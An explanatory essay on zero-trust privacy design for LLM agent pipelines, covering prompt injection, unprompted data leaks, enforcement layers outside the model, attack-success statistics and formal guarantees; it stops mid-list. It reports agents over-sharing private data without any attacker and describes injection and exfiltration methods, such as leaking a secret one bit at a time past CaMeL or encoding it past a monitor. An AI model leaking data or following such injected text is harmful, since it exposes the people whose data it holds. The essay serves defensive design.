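# Zero-trust design for LLM agent pipelines: privacy guarantees that do not depend on the model's reasoning

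## Agents, prompt injection and the idea of zero trust

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools that can search a mailbox, open a file, query a database or send a message. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works towards it over several steps, often with nobody watching. Many agents handle private data, such as correspondence, customer records or payroll tables.

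With a chatbot, a developer could protect private data by filtering the answer before anyone saw it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in LLM agents, explains that this single filter is not enough for an agent, because sensitive text passes through search queries, function arguments and stored notes before there is an answer to filter. Stored notes can also carry that text from one session into the next, and an agent tends to hold broader permissions than any one task requires. Zero-trust design assumes that the model will at some point mishandle the data it can reach, so it places the privacy rules in ordinary software outside the model.

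### The agent loop

An agent pipeline consists of one or more language models, the tools they can call, and the ordinary software that connects them. The central piece of that software, the orchestrator, passes text to the models and carries out the actions they propose. The text a model receives as input at a given step is its context.

For example, an office worker named Alex might have a mail assistant with tools to read the inbox, read files and send mail. Priya, a colleague, has sent Alex confidential sales figures. Marco, who is not allowed to see those figures, has written to ask when the next planning meeting is. Alex tells the assistant to answer Marco.

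1. The orchestrator assembles the context: the developer's standing instructions, a description of the three tools, and Alex's request.
2. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. Here it asks for the inbox.
3. The orchestrator runs the function with Alex's credentials and adds the result to the context, which now holds Priya's mail as well as Marco's.
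4. The orchestrator runs the model again on the longer context. This time the output is a call to send mail, with Marco's address and the text of a reply.
5. The orchestrator sends the mail and adds a confirmation to the context. The model's next output is a short message to Alex with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

*How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its own models, describes this division of labour by stating that the model "never runs anything on its own". At step 4 the model has only produced text describing a mail. The orchestrator determines whether the mail is sent, and a check between steps 4 and 5 can refuse it regardless of the reasoning or confusion that led to the request. Software that performs this check is an enforcement layer. Some tools, however, run on the model provider's servers rather than the developer's. For those tools, the provider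 operates part of the system that executes the call, and the call may never pass through a check in the developer's own code.

### Prompt injection

Suppose the last line of Marco's email asks any automated assistant to paste Priya's latest figures into the reply. After step 3, that line is in the same context as Alex's request. If the model treats it as an instruction, the call at step 4 will contain the figures. Prompt injection is text that the model treats as an instruction even though it comes from material the agent is reading.

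Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker without access to the system can plant instructions wherever the model is likely to retrieve them. They demonstrated such attacks on test applications built on GPT-4 and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which followed instructions on a web page even when they were hidden from the human reader. They also foresaw Alex's situation, in which an assistant with access to personal data reads mail containing instructions and can send mail itself. Such an assistant could forward the malicious text to the next victim, as a computer worm does.

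Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by giving the database the command and the data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. David C argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that language models have no equivalent fix. A model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from data. Developers can make attacks harder by marking untrusted passages or training the model to give them less weight, but neither measure creates a boundary between commands and data.

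*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that it is too narrow to think of prompt injection as an instruction hidden in data. In its example, an email requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The email makes a factual claim rather than giving the assistant an order, and if the claim is true, the refund is proper. To test detection software on such cases, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause, which either asserts that the assistant already has authority to act or makes a neutral request. Two widely used injection detectors, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. A detector that reads only the email could not do much better even in principle, because whether the claim is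 false depends on what the user has authorised, and the email does not contain that information.

### Leaks with no attacker

The figures may still reach Marco even if his mail is innocent. The model, asked for a full and helpful reply, might add background on the quarter from Priya's mail.

Researchers usually describe this kind of error with the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, so no information is private in itself. Priya may give Alex her figures in confidence, but passing them from Alex to Marco breaks that condition.

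Models apply such norms unevenly. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks in mail, documents, calendars and eight other applications. None of the tasks involved an attacker or asked for protected information. In one, a human-resources employee asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included the candidate's background-check record when it sent the update to the hiring manager. The leak rate, here the share of tasks in which at least one protected item reached someone who should not have had it, ranged from 32.5% for the best agent to 94.4% for the worst. Every agent completed more than 93% of the tasks, so doing the tasks well did not prevent leaks. The agents were more careful with data that looks sensitive, leaking an average of 17.1% of credit-card details compared with 84.7% of personal preferences.

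These rates do not estimate how often agents leak in daily use. Guo and colleagues wrote the instructions to encourage over-sharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which a separate trial agent had already leaked. They also withheld the privacy rules from the tested agents. The experiment does show that current models leak without any outside provocation when left to infer the rules. The amount of material in the context also matters. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) increased the number of sensitive and necessary items in the context of GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, from one of each to twelve of each. Violations rose at every step, while the model passed on less of what the task needed.

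A filter that catches every malicious instruction would not prevent these cases. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about an agent that helps debug a program. The agent may load passwords from a configuration file and later include them in a report to a teammate. Each tool call matches the user's intent, because the user wanted the file read and the report sent. The violation is that the second call included the passwords.

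### Zero trust and its older roots

Companies long relied on firewalls to keep outsiders off their networks. Anyone inside could reach most of the network, including an intruder who had got past the firewall. The analyst John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" for the opposite approach while at the research firm Forrester, building on earlier work at the US Department of Defense and in an industry group, the Jericho Forum.

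The standard account of zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each access request, granting only the privilege needed, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". A request from inside the company's network has to meet the same conditions as one from outside, and permission to use one resource does not extend to another. A policy decision point decides on the request, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection. Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint is trusted throughout the boarding area. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoints closer to the resources they protect, though some trust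 always remains, at least in the checkpoints.

The principle of least privilege is much older. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is as useful when an assistant makes a mistake as when it is deceived. An assistant that only has to answer Marco about a meeting needs Marco's mail and Alex's calendar, but not Priya's figures. They also recommended that a system refuse access by default and grant it only on stated conditions, since a mistake in such a system usually causes a refusal, which somebody notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been refused and may go unnoticed for years.

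*The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) illustrates a limit of least privilege with a story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler (a program that translates other programs) had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost. The compiler needed to write both in its directory and to files that users named, so nobody could have removed either power. Its authority came from two sources, the user and its own permissions, and it had no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises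 its holder to use it. The user would have had to supply a token for the billing file, which they did not have.

Alex's assistant is a deputy of the same kind. Alex gives it the power to read Priya's mail and to send messages, but the idea of combining the two may come from Marco. David C draws the same comparison, but notes that engineers could repair the compiler, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to rely on safeguards that contain no language model and that limit what the system can do. He also passes on a rule that grew out of a public exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, once the assistant had read Marco's mail, it could do only what Marco may do.

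A study for the US Air Force supplied the third root. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for a panel that had to work out how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The panel took as its opponent a malicious user with a legitimate account who can run any program he likes. Its answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

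- The mechanism must always be invoked. Any program that can bypass it becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny.
- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker would begin by altering it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because without that nobody can know that it meets the other two.

Anderson applied these tests to the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory but suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, for instance to read a file. The operating system could not serve as the monitor itself because, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to verify. Attack exercises against it had succeeded repeatedly. But Anderson put little weight on failed exercises, because a team that finds no way in has shown only that the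 system's security is unknown. Likewise, an assistant's security is unknown even if it has resisted every injection its developers could think of.

### When the untrusted component is the model

Alex's assistant could run inside a faultless zero-trust network, prove its identity at every request, and still email the figures to Marco. Identity checks would not stop it, because it acts with Alex's credentials, and Alex is allowed to read Priya's mail and write to Marco. A deceived or mistaken model is more like Anderson's malicious user than an intruder at the firewall, since it has legitimate access and might do anything with it. Designing for that case means assuming that the model can produce any sequence of outputs and asking what the surrounding software would then allow. A property that holds whatever the model outputs is a model-independent guarantee, but it still depends on certain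 other components, the trusted parts, working correctly.

Anderson's requirements apply to the enforcement layer with little change. Every tool call must pass through it, including calls to tools on a provider's servers. No tool call may alter its rules, so an assistant that can write files must not be able to write to the policy file. The layer must also be simple enough to verify, which rules out the common shortcut of using a second language model to review the first. TaskShield, for example, uses an LLM to judge whether each tool call serves the user's goal. Qu and colleagues object that an attacker who adapts to this checker can deceive it too, a weakness that a short program comparing a recipient with a list does not have.

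A plain list of permissions is not enough, though, because the assistant may read the inbox and may send mail to Marco, and the leak consists of those two permitted acts, one after the other. Saltzer and Schroeder already distinguished access control from what they called "putting strings on information", meaning control that persists after a program has obtained the data. One of the few systems they knew of that attempted this, ADEPT, marked each output file with the highest classification of anything the program had read. An enforcement layer for Alex needs a similar way to track whether the text of an outgoing mail may derive from Priya's figures.

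Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack like the refund one without also blocking some genuine requests. They are probably right, but the limit they describe reduces how much useful work the agent can do without weakening the rule itself. If the software never lets Priya's figures go to Marco, it will still block them after Priya changes her mind, until somebody with the authority to do so makes an exception. The enforcement layer also doesn't improve the model's judgement. If a misleading mail from Marco leads the assistant to give Alex a slanted summary, the software has nothing to refuse, because no data has gone to anyone who isn't allowed to have it.

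## How far an instruction to the model can be relied on

The simplest way to keep Priya's figures from Marco is to tell the assistant not to send them. A developer can add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that open every context, forbidding the assistant to pass confidential figures to anyone who did not already receive them. This takes a minute, needs no new software, and will probably work most of the time. The first design decision is therefore which rules need only an instruction and which also need an enforcement layer.

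### How these defences work

A rule in the system prompt protects Priya only if the model gives it more weight than whatever it reads later. Some developers repeat the rules after the untrusted text, or put that text between markers and tell the model to treat it as data. Microsoft combines firmly worded system prompts with a marking technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Companies that build models can also train them to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's second and text found in an email last.

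Other defences add a classifier, a separate model with one narrow job. Anthropic uses two kinds with its Claude models. "Probes" check each tool result for text that looks like an injected instruction before the agent acts on it. A product setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that an attack has to defeat both layers to succeed.

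A classifier can block a call regardless of what the agent's model outputs, but it is also a learned model, so it fails Anderson's requirement that people can verify the mechanism. As with a prompt or training, the developer gets a measured rate of how often attempts by certain attackers succeeded in certain scenarios.

### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared defences a developer can add without retraining the model. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, a system prompt containing three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. A second copy of Gemini played a user trying to extract them. It sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, revising its approach based on the replies. The researchers switched off Gemini's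 built-in safety filters to measure only the added defences.

A short program scored every reply from 0 to 1. Each secret that appeared word for word added 0.30, and the bot's name or a run of seven or more words from the system prompt added less. Deep and colleagues treated 0.9, the score for all three secrets, as a critical leak.

| Configuration | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Nothing | Full disclosure in round 9 |
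| Input screening | Pattern rules and an LLM classifier check the user's message | Critical leak in round 39 |
| Security directives | The system prompt forbids revealing credentials | Critical leak in round 49 |
| Delimiters | Markers around the user's message label it as data | Critical leak in round 84 |
| Instruction hierarchy | The prompt ranks its own rules above the user's | Critical leak in round 247 |
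| Sandwich | Security rules stand at both ends of the prompt | Critical leak in round 277 |
| Output filter | A program blocks replies containing text from the system prompt | No leak in 500 rounds |
| All defences combined | Every measure above | No leak in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | Every measure but one | Fragments in 23 of 5,000 replies, no secret |

The defences failed abruptly. Leak scores stayed near zero for most of a campaign, then rose to 0.9 or more in a single round. After 25 rounds, the worst leak from the sandwich arrangement was a fragment scoring 0.05, so a team that stopped testing then would have judged it effective.

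Input screening failed first, even though part of it was ordinary code outside the model. A request can be phrased in endless ways, so a list of forbidden phrasings always has gaps. The output filter only had to recognise the contents of one known document.

Deep and colleagues ran the two configurations that included the filter three times each, and found no leaks in what they count as 15,000 attacks (six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000). But their experiment could hardly have detected a failure of the filter, because the scoring program looked for the same kind of literal match that the filter blocked. If a reply had reworded or encoded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

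A better argument for the filter than the experiment is that no listed string can leave verbatim in a reply, whatever the model has been led to output, if the code is correct and every reply passes through it. This guarantee does not depend on the model, but it is narrow. It suits an authentication token, which is useless unless copied exactly, much better than it suits Priya's figures. If her mail gives revenue of 4,180,000, a filter that looks for that number will pass a reply that mentions "a little under 4.2 million". A filter on replies to the user also has no effect on an email the agent sends through a tool.

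Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing and whose product the paper recommends. The main comparison covers only one model. In a smaller test with the normal safeguards but no added defence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within ten rounds, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to disclose all three secrets in one reply. The same model served as both attacker and target in each run, so Claude's slower leak may partly reflect a weaker attack.

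Even so, the last row of the table supports keeping the prompt-based measures. Together they kept the worst score to 0.10, which is below the score for leaking even one secret, whereas each measure alone eventually allowed a critical leak.

### What training adds

The instruction hierarchy in that comparison consisted of a few sentences in a prompt. Training the hierarchy into the model should work better, and a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan indicates roughly how much. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models from nine developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute helped design the competition.

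In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary job, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages or fixing a bug. The participant controlled one piece of text that a stranger could plausibly have written, and used it to try to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final message to the user also gave no sign of the action. This matters for privacy because it means Alex can't be relied on to notice a leak afterwards.

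About 3.2% of the attacks (8,648) succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate depended more on who had trained the model than on how capable it was. Across the 13 models, scores on a science test correlated only weakly with resistance to attack, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

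Attacks on Opus 4.5 had a success rate of only 0.5%, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed on the other models the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model, so an attacker can develop attacks against one model and use them on another.

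Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have to guess both. "Upper bound" seems too strong, though, because the rate is an average over people of very different skill, and a small group produced a large share of the successes. A skilled attacker who keeps only the best attempts will do better than the average.

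### Current rates

The models in the competition date from late 2025, and newer ones do much better. Gray Swan has since built a benchmark that replays attacks known to work across several models. Anthropic's July 2026 results used a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Against Claude Opus 5 without probes or auto mode, an attacker succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

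Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 web environments, where professional testers had ten attempts to attack it in each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. With auto mode on, none succeeded. Coding was harder to secure. Anthropic tested it with an automated attacker that had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models and had 200 attempts at each. With probes running, only 0.18% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in four of the 40 scenarios.

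Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has newer figures from an enlarged benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts and 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Nearly all the successful attacks came in tasks where the agent operates a graphical interface by looking at the screen and clicking. The success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for those tasks and 0.0% for agents that call tools, as Alex's does.

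Opus 5 did worse on the new benchmark than it had in July. The attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 0.4% for one attempt and from 2.0% to 4.8% for 15 attempts. The test conditions differed slightly because Anthropic's other safety classifiers passed some requests to Opus 4.8 in September, but Anthropic found that these handovers did not affect the success rate for Fable 5.1. The new attacks are the most likely explanation for the increase. The published rate depends on the set of attacks as well as the model, so it can double in two months without any change to the model.

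Figures like these are not available for every model. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by late spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link its models to outside services, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. Failure rates also depend on how the attack reaches the model, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports. OpenAI's later results for GPT-5.6 show low rates for attacks made directly through the chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which are the rates a developer needs when protecting a mailbox.

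### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. Then all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For p = 0.2%, this comes to about 3% after 15 attempts and 86% after 1,000. The measured figure for Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%. Rounding explains some of the gap, since a true rate of 0.15% would also appear as 0.2% and would give 2.2%. The rest is probably because the attempts are not independent. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and more attempts don't raise the success rate in a scenario where the attack never works.

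In Anthropic's test of Opus 5 on graphical interfaces, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the 2,800 succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes fell in a single scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about two thirds of them.

The same kind of unevenness could account for the Gray Swan figures. If attempts succeeded 5.6% of the time in one scenario in every 28 and never in the others, the average success rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% within 15. The table compares the formula with these and other published results. The Opus 4.5 results, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 results come from VentureBeat.

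| Model and test | Success at one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, September benchmark | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5, July benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, September benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
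| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |

The formula always overstates the average risk, and the error grows with the number of attempts, so the 86% after 1,000 attempts is not a forecast for Opus 5. In the example with one weak scenario in 28, the average would never exceed 3.6%.

The average over 28 scenarios is less reassuring than it sounds, because a developer runs one pipeline without knowing whether it resembles the weak scenario or the other 27. If it resembles the weak one, the chance of at least one success is 58% in 15 attempts and almost 100% in 1,000.

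An attacker may also send one attempt to each of many people. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the average chance of success is 0.2%, the expected number of compromised assistants is two, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Dependence affects only how the compromises cluster. For instance, there may be a small chance that many assistants fail together.

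A test that records no successful attacks also has limits. The browser test made 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 in auto mode, and none succeeded. Even if those attempts were an independent random sample of everything attackers might do, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.23%, at the 95% confidence level. The attempts came from a particular group of testers, so the result is weaker evidence about other attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) showed that attackers who adapt to a defence can get past it even when the defence's own tests had recorded no successful attacks.

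### The case for trusting the model

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes an optimistic view in its title, and there is a serious argument for it. Within one generation of models, the success rate of attacks on Anthropic's unprotected browser agent fell by almost 90%. Anthropic adds that its testers could practise on the same scenarios it measured and make many attempts, whereas a real attacker seldom knows the details of the target and risks detection with every try. If few people attack a given pipeline, and each has well below a 1% chance of success, the expected loss may be smaller than the cost of building and maintaining an enforcement layer, and companies routinely accept risks of that size.

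A capable model can also handle cases that no rule anticipated. Suppose a colleague mentions in an email to Alex that Priya is in hospital, and a client later asks why Priya has not replied. Nobody marked the email as confidential, and the company's written policy covers only sales figures and salaries. A sensible assistant would tell the client that Priya is away and offer to help. A program that compares recipients with a list would let the news of her hospital stay through. It would also block a harmless request that happened to match a rule.

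This second argument is stronger because it concerns something an enforcement layer cannot do at all. But it depends on the model having good judgement, and every agent that Guo and colleagues tested leaked data without an attacker, though on tasks they had chosen to invite over-sharing. Low injection rates are not evidence about such leaks, because injection tests count only successful attacks.

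A low attack success rate is less reassuring when someone wants the data. The rate is an average over inputs that testers chose, and an attacker will choose different ones. Engineers can use averages to plan for component failures because those failures aren't deliberate, but an attacker who finds the one phrasing in a thousand that works will send only that phrasing. A low average also doesn't limit the damage, since a single success could forward the whole mailbox. PYMNTS described even a 1% attack success rate against Anthropic's browser extension as a meaningful risk, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

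Attack success rates can also change when the developer switches models. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded in about 1% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against Mythos 5, a more capable model. With auto mode on, the classifiers reduced both rates to zero in this test. A developer who relied on the model alone and upgraded it for better results would have made the privacy rule less reliable, even though its wording stayed the same.

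### Dividing the rules

To decide where to put a rule, a developer can suppose that the model breaks it once, at a moment an attacker chooses, and consider the consequences. If the assistant writes to Marco in the wrong tone or includes a paragraph he did not need, Alex can apologise. Rules about tone, relevance and length therefore belong in the system prompt, and a program could hardly enforce them anyway. If the assistant sends Marco the sales figures, nobody can take them back. A ban on sending him those figures therefore belongs in the enforcement layer, as does a ban on mailing any address outside the company, if Alex's employer wants one.

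Rules of this second kind should usually appear in the prompt as well. An assistant with the rule in its context will propose fewer calls that the software has to refuse, so it will finish more of its work. If the model breaks the rule anyway, the software refuses the call and prevents the leak.

The hardest rules to enforce are important ones that no program can express, such as a rule against revealing anything Priya would want kept quiet. Only a model or a person can apply such a rule. The developer can write it into the prompt, choose a model with a good record and ask Alex to confirm doubtful messages, but the assistant will still have some failure rate. If even a low rate is too high, the developer can only keep the material away from the assistant or limit whom the assistant can write to after reading it.

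## Writing down the guarantee and what it assumes

A colleague would understand an instruction not to send Marco the sales figures, but a program needs a more detailed rule. The instruction doesn't specify whether a rounded total counts as a sales figure, whether Marco may learn that sales fell, or which software has to work correctly for the rule to hold. The developer has to write down these details before anyone can check whether the pipeline follows the rule.

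### The general form

A model-independent guarantee has this form:

If the trusted parts work, and the labels and policy are right, then for every sequence of model outputs, property P holds.

In symbols, let A stand for the assumptions in the first half, o for a sequence of model outputs, and run(o) for everything the pipeline does when the model produces that sequence:

A ⇒ for every o, P(run(o)).

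A guarantee that holds "for every" sequence of model outputs does not require predicting what the model will do. It covers outputs that result from a clever injection as well as those that result from a mistake. A single sequence that violates the guarantee refutes it, however low the attack success rate. *Trident* (2026), a design for agents that must act on untrusted content, proves guarantees of this kind. Its proofs allow each model to return any answer its interface permits and do not assume that the model follows instructions.

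All the remaining uncertainty is about whether the assumptions in A are true. If one is false, the statement no longer guarantees privacy. The developer also has to measure utility separately, because a pipeline that refuses every call leaks nothing. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the same warning about a security criterion discussed below.

### Access rules

The simplest choice for P is an access rule, under which no executed call breaks the policy. For outgoing mail it can be written as

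for every executed call c and every item d that c sends: recipients(c) ⊆ readers(d).

Here readers(d) is the set of people who may read d. For Priya's figures, that set is Priya and Alex, so emailing the figures to Marco breaks the rule. Costa, Köpf and colleagues use this rule in FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They point out that the rule does not stop prompt injection by itself. Marco's text may still change what the assistant does, but it cannot make the assistant send data to someone outside the reader set.

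An auditor can tell from the log of one run whether that run followed an access rule, provided the log records where each piece of outgoing text came from.

### Noninterference

A stricter choice for P is noninterference, which requires that changing a secret changes nothing an unauthorised observer sees. For Marco, this means that if Priya's figures had been different and everything else the same, he would have received exactly the same mail:

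for every model M and all secrets s and s′: view(run(M, s, x)) = view(run(M, s′, x)).

Here x is everything except the secret, including the incoming mail, and view selects what the observer sees. M is a complete rule for turning contexts into outputs, whereas the general form had only a sequence of outputs. This matters because a model that has read the figures can base its next output on them, and the comparison would miss that leak if both runs used the same fixed sequence.

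The comparison also has to exclude differences due to chance, since a model may word the same reply differently each time. *Trident* and Dongol hold the random choices fixed across the two runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) instead compares the probabilities of what the observer sees, and its noninterference theorem has a machine-checked proof.

No single log can show a breach of noninterference, because noninterference is a hyperproperty. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) explains this term, from Clarkson and Schneider, as a property of sets of runs rather than individual ones.

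### Where the two come apart

Suppose the assistant may send Marco one of two fixed replies, which the developer wrote and anyone can read. One puts the planning meeting on Thursday and the other on Friday. Marco's mail asks the assistant to choose Thursday if revenue was above four million.

| | Revenue is 4,180,000 | Revenue is 3,900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to Marco | Thursday | Friday |
| Text from Priya's mail in the reply | None | None |
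| Access rule | Holds | Holds |

The access rule holds in both runs, but noninterference fails because Marco's view differs between them. He has learned one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Since 4,180,000 is less than 2²² (4,194,304), 22 such replies could give him the exact figure without breaking the access rule.

Garby and colleagues describe a version in which an injected instruction sends an email only if a bank balance is above some threshold. CaMeL, a defence that tracks data through a program the model writes, blocks the direct form of this attack. Garby and colleagues found a variant that CaMeL does not block, and showed that an attacker could use CaMeL's automatic retries to collect a whole secret one bit at a time.

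A pipeline can also break an access rule while satisfying noninterference. If the policy bans all mail to addresses outside the company, sending a lunch menu to a supplier breaks it, but the supplier learns nothing about Priya's figures.

Noninterference is often too strict to be useful. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's availability, which violates noninterference even though sharing that information is the assistant's job. Costa and colleagues argue that enforcing noninterference would essentially forbid any call with publicly visible effects after a call that may have read a secret. FIDES therefore enforces a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which covers data copied into a call but not what an observer can infer from the choice of calls.

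Dongol's alternative, relative security, compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but whose model never obeys text from strangers. A leak counts against the real agent only if the reference agent would not have it. Sending the calendar to a stranger passes, because an ordinary meeting request would have obtained it too, but sending a password reset code fails. This avoids writing a release policy for every task, but it accepts any over-sharing already in the plan, so it would miss many of the leaks that occur with no attacker.

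*Trident* quantifies a related property, the influence of untrusted text on the agent. With a budget of b bits, all possible attacker texts together can produce at most 2ᵇ different observable runs. At b = 0 only one run is possible, which is noninterference with the attacker's text in place of the secret. Useful tasks need a larger budget. The median run on *Trident*'s own benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers about untrusted content and another 5 to 10 for success or failure messages, depending on the model. A budget of 24 bits allows almost 17 million different runs. The bound is correct but loose, and the protection in those experiments came from the policy, hiding untrusted text from the planning model, and user review.

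### The trusted parts

For a typical pipeline, the assumptions in A concern five parts.

| Part | What has to be true | A failure that breaks the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator, with its enforcement layer | Every action passes the check, and the call that runs is the one that passed | A script written by the agent sends mail directly |
| Tools | Each tool does what its description states and nothing else | A calendar tool uploads the inbox |
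| Identity service | It links each address to the right person | A group address includes Marco |
| Label source | Every protected item has the right set of readers | Nobody labels Priya's second mail |
| Policy | It expresses what the people responsible want | It lists the whole sales team as readers |

These parts depend on others. *Agent libOS* (2026) adds the programming-language interpreter, the storage system, the operating system and any person who approves a release. The statement also needs to include the model's provider, because it receives whatever enters the context. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker, and note that running the model locally removes the need for this assumption.

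KAIROS checks an agent's actions at the edge of a virtual machine, where tool calls and scripts the agent writes itself both appear as file or network operations. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that, even if the agent is fully hostile, every effect passes through the monitor, no effect becomes irreversible before release, and nobody outside observes a refused effect. They do not guarantee that the monitor releases the right effects, since an agent can encode a secret so that the monitor fails to detect it. A buyer should therefore ask whether a product guarantees only that effects are checked or also that the decisions to release them are correct.

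The weakest assumption is often that tools are trustworthy. Qu and colleagues note that most defences assume this, and cite an audit of 42,447 third-party add-ons for agents in which 26.1% had at least one security vulnerability.

Some designs include a language model among the trusted parts. *AgentKernel* (2026) acknowledges that two of its checks are LLM-based classifiers, so a guarantee that relies on their decisions depends on a model.

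### The statement for Alex's assistant

The developer can now replace the ban with a full statement:

Once Priya's figures have entered the context, the pipeline takes no action that anyone except Alex and Priya can observe, whatever the model outputs and whatever anyone writes to Alex.

It rests on these assumptions:

1. Every action passes through the enforcement layer, and the assistant cannot change that layer's code or policy.
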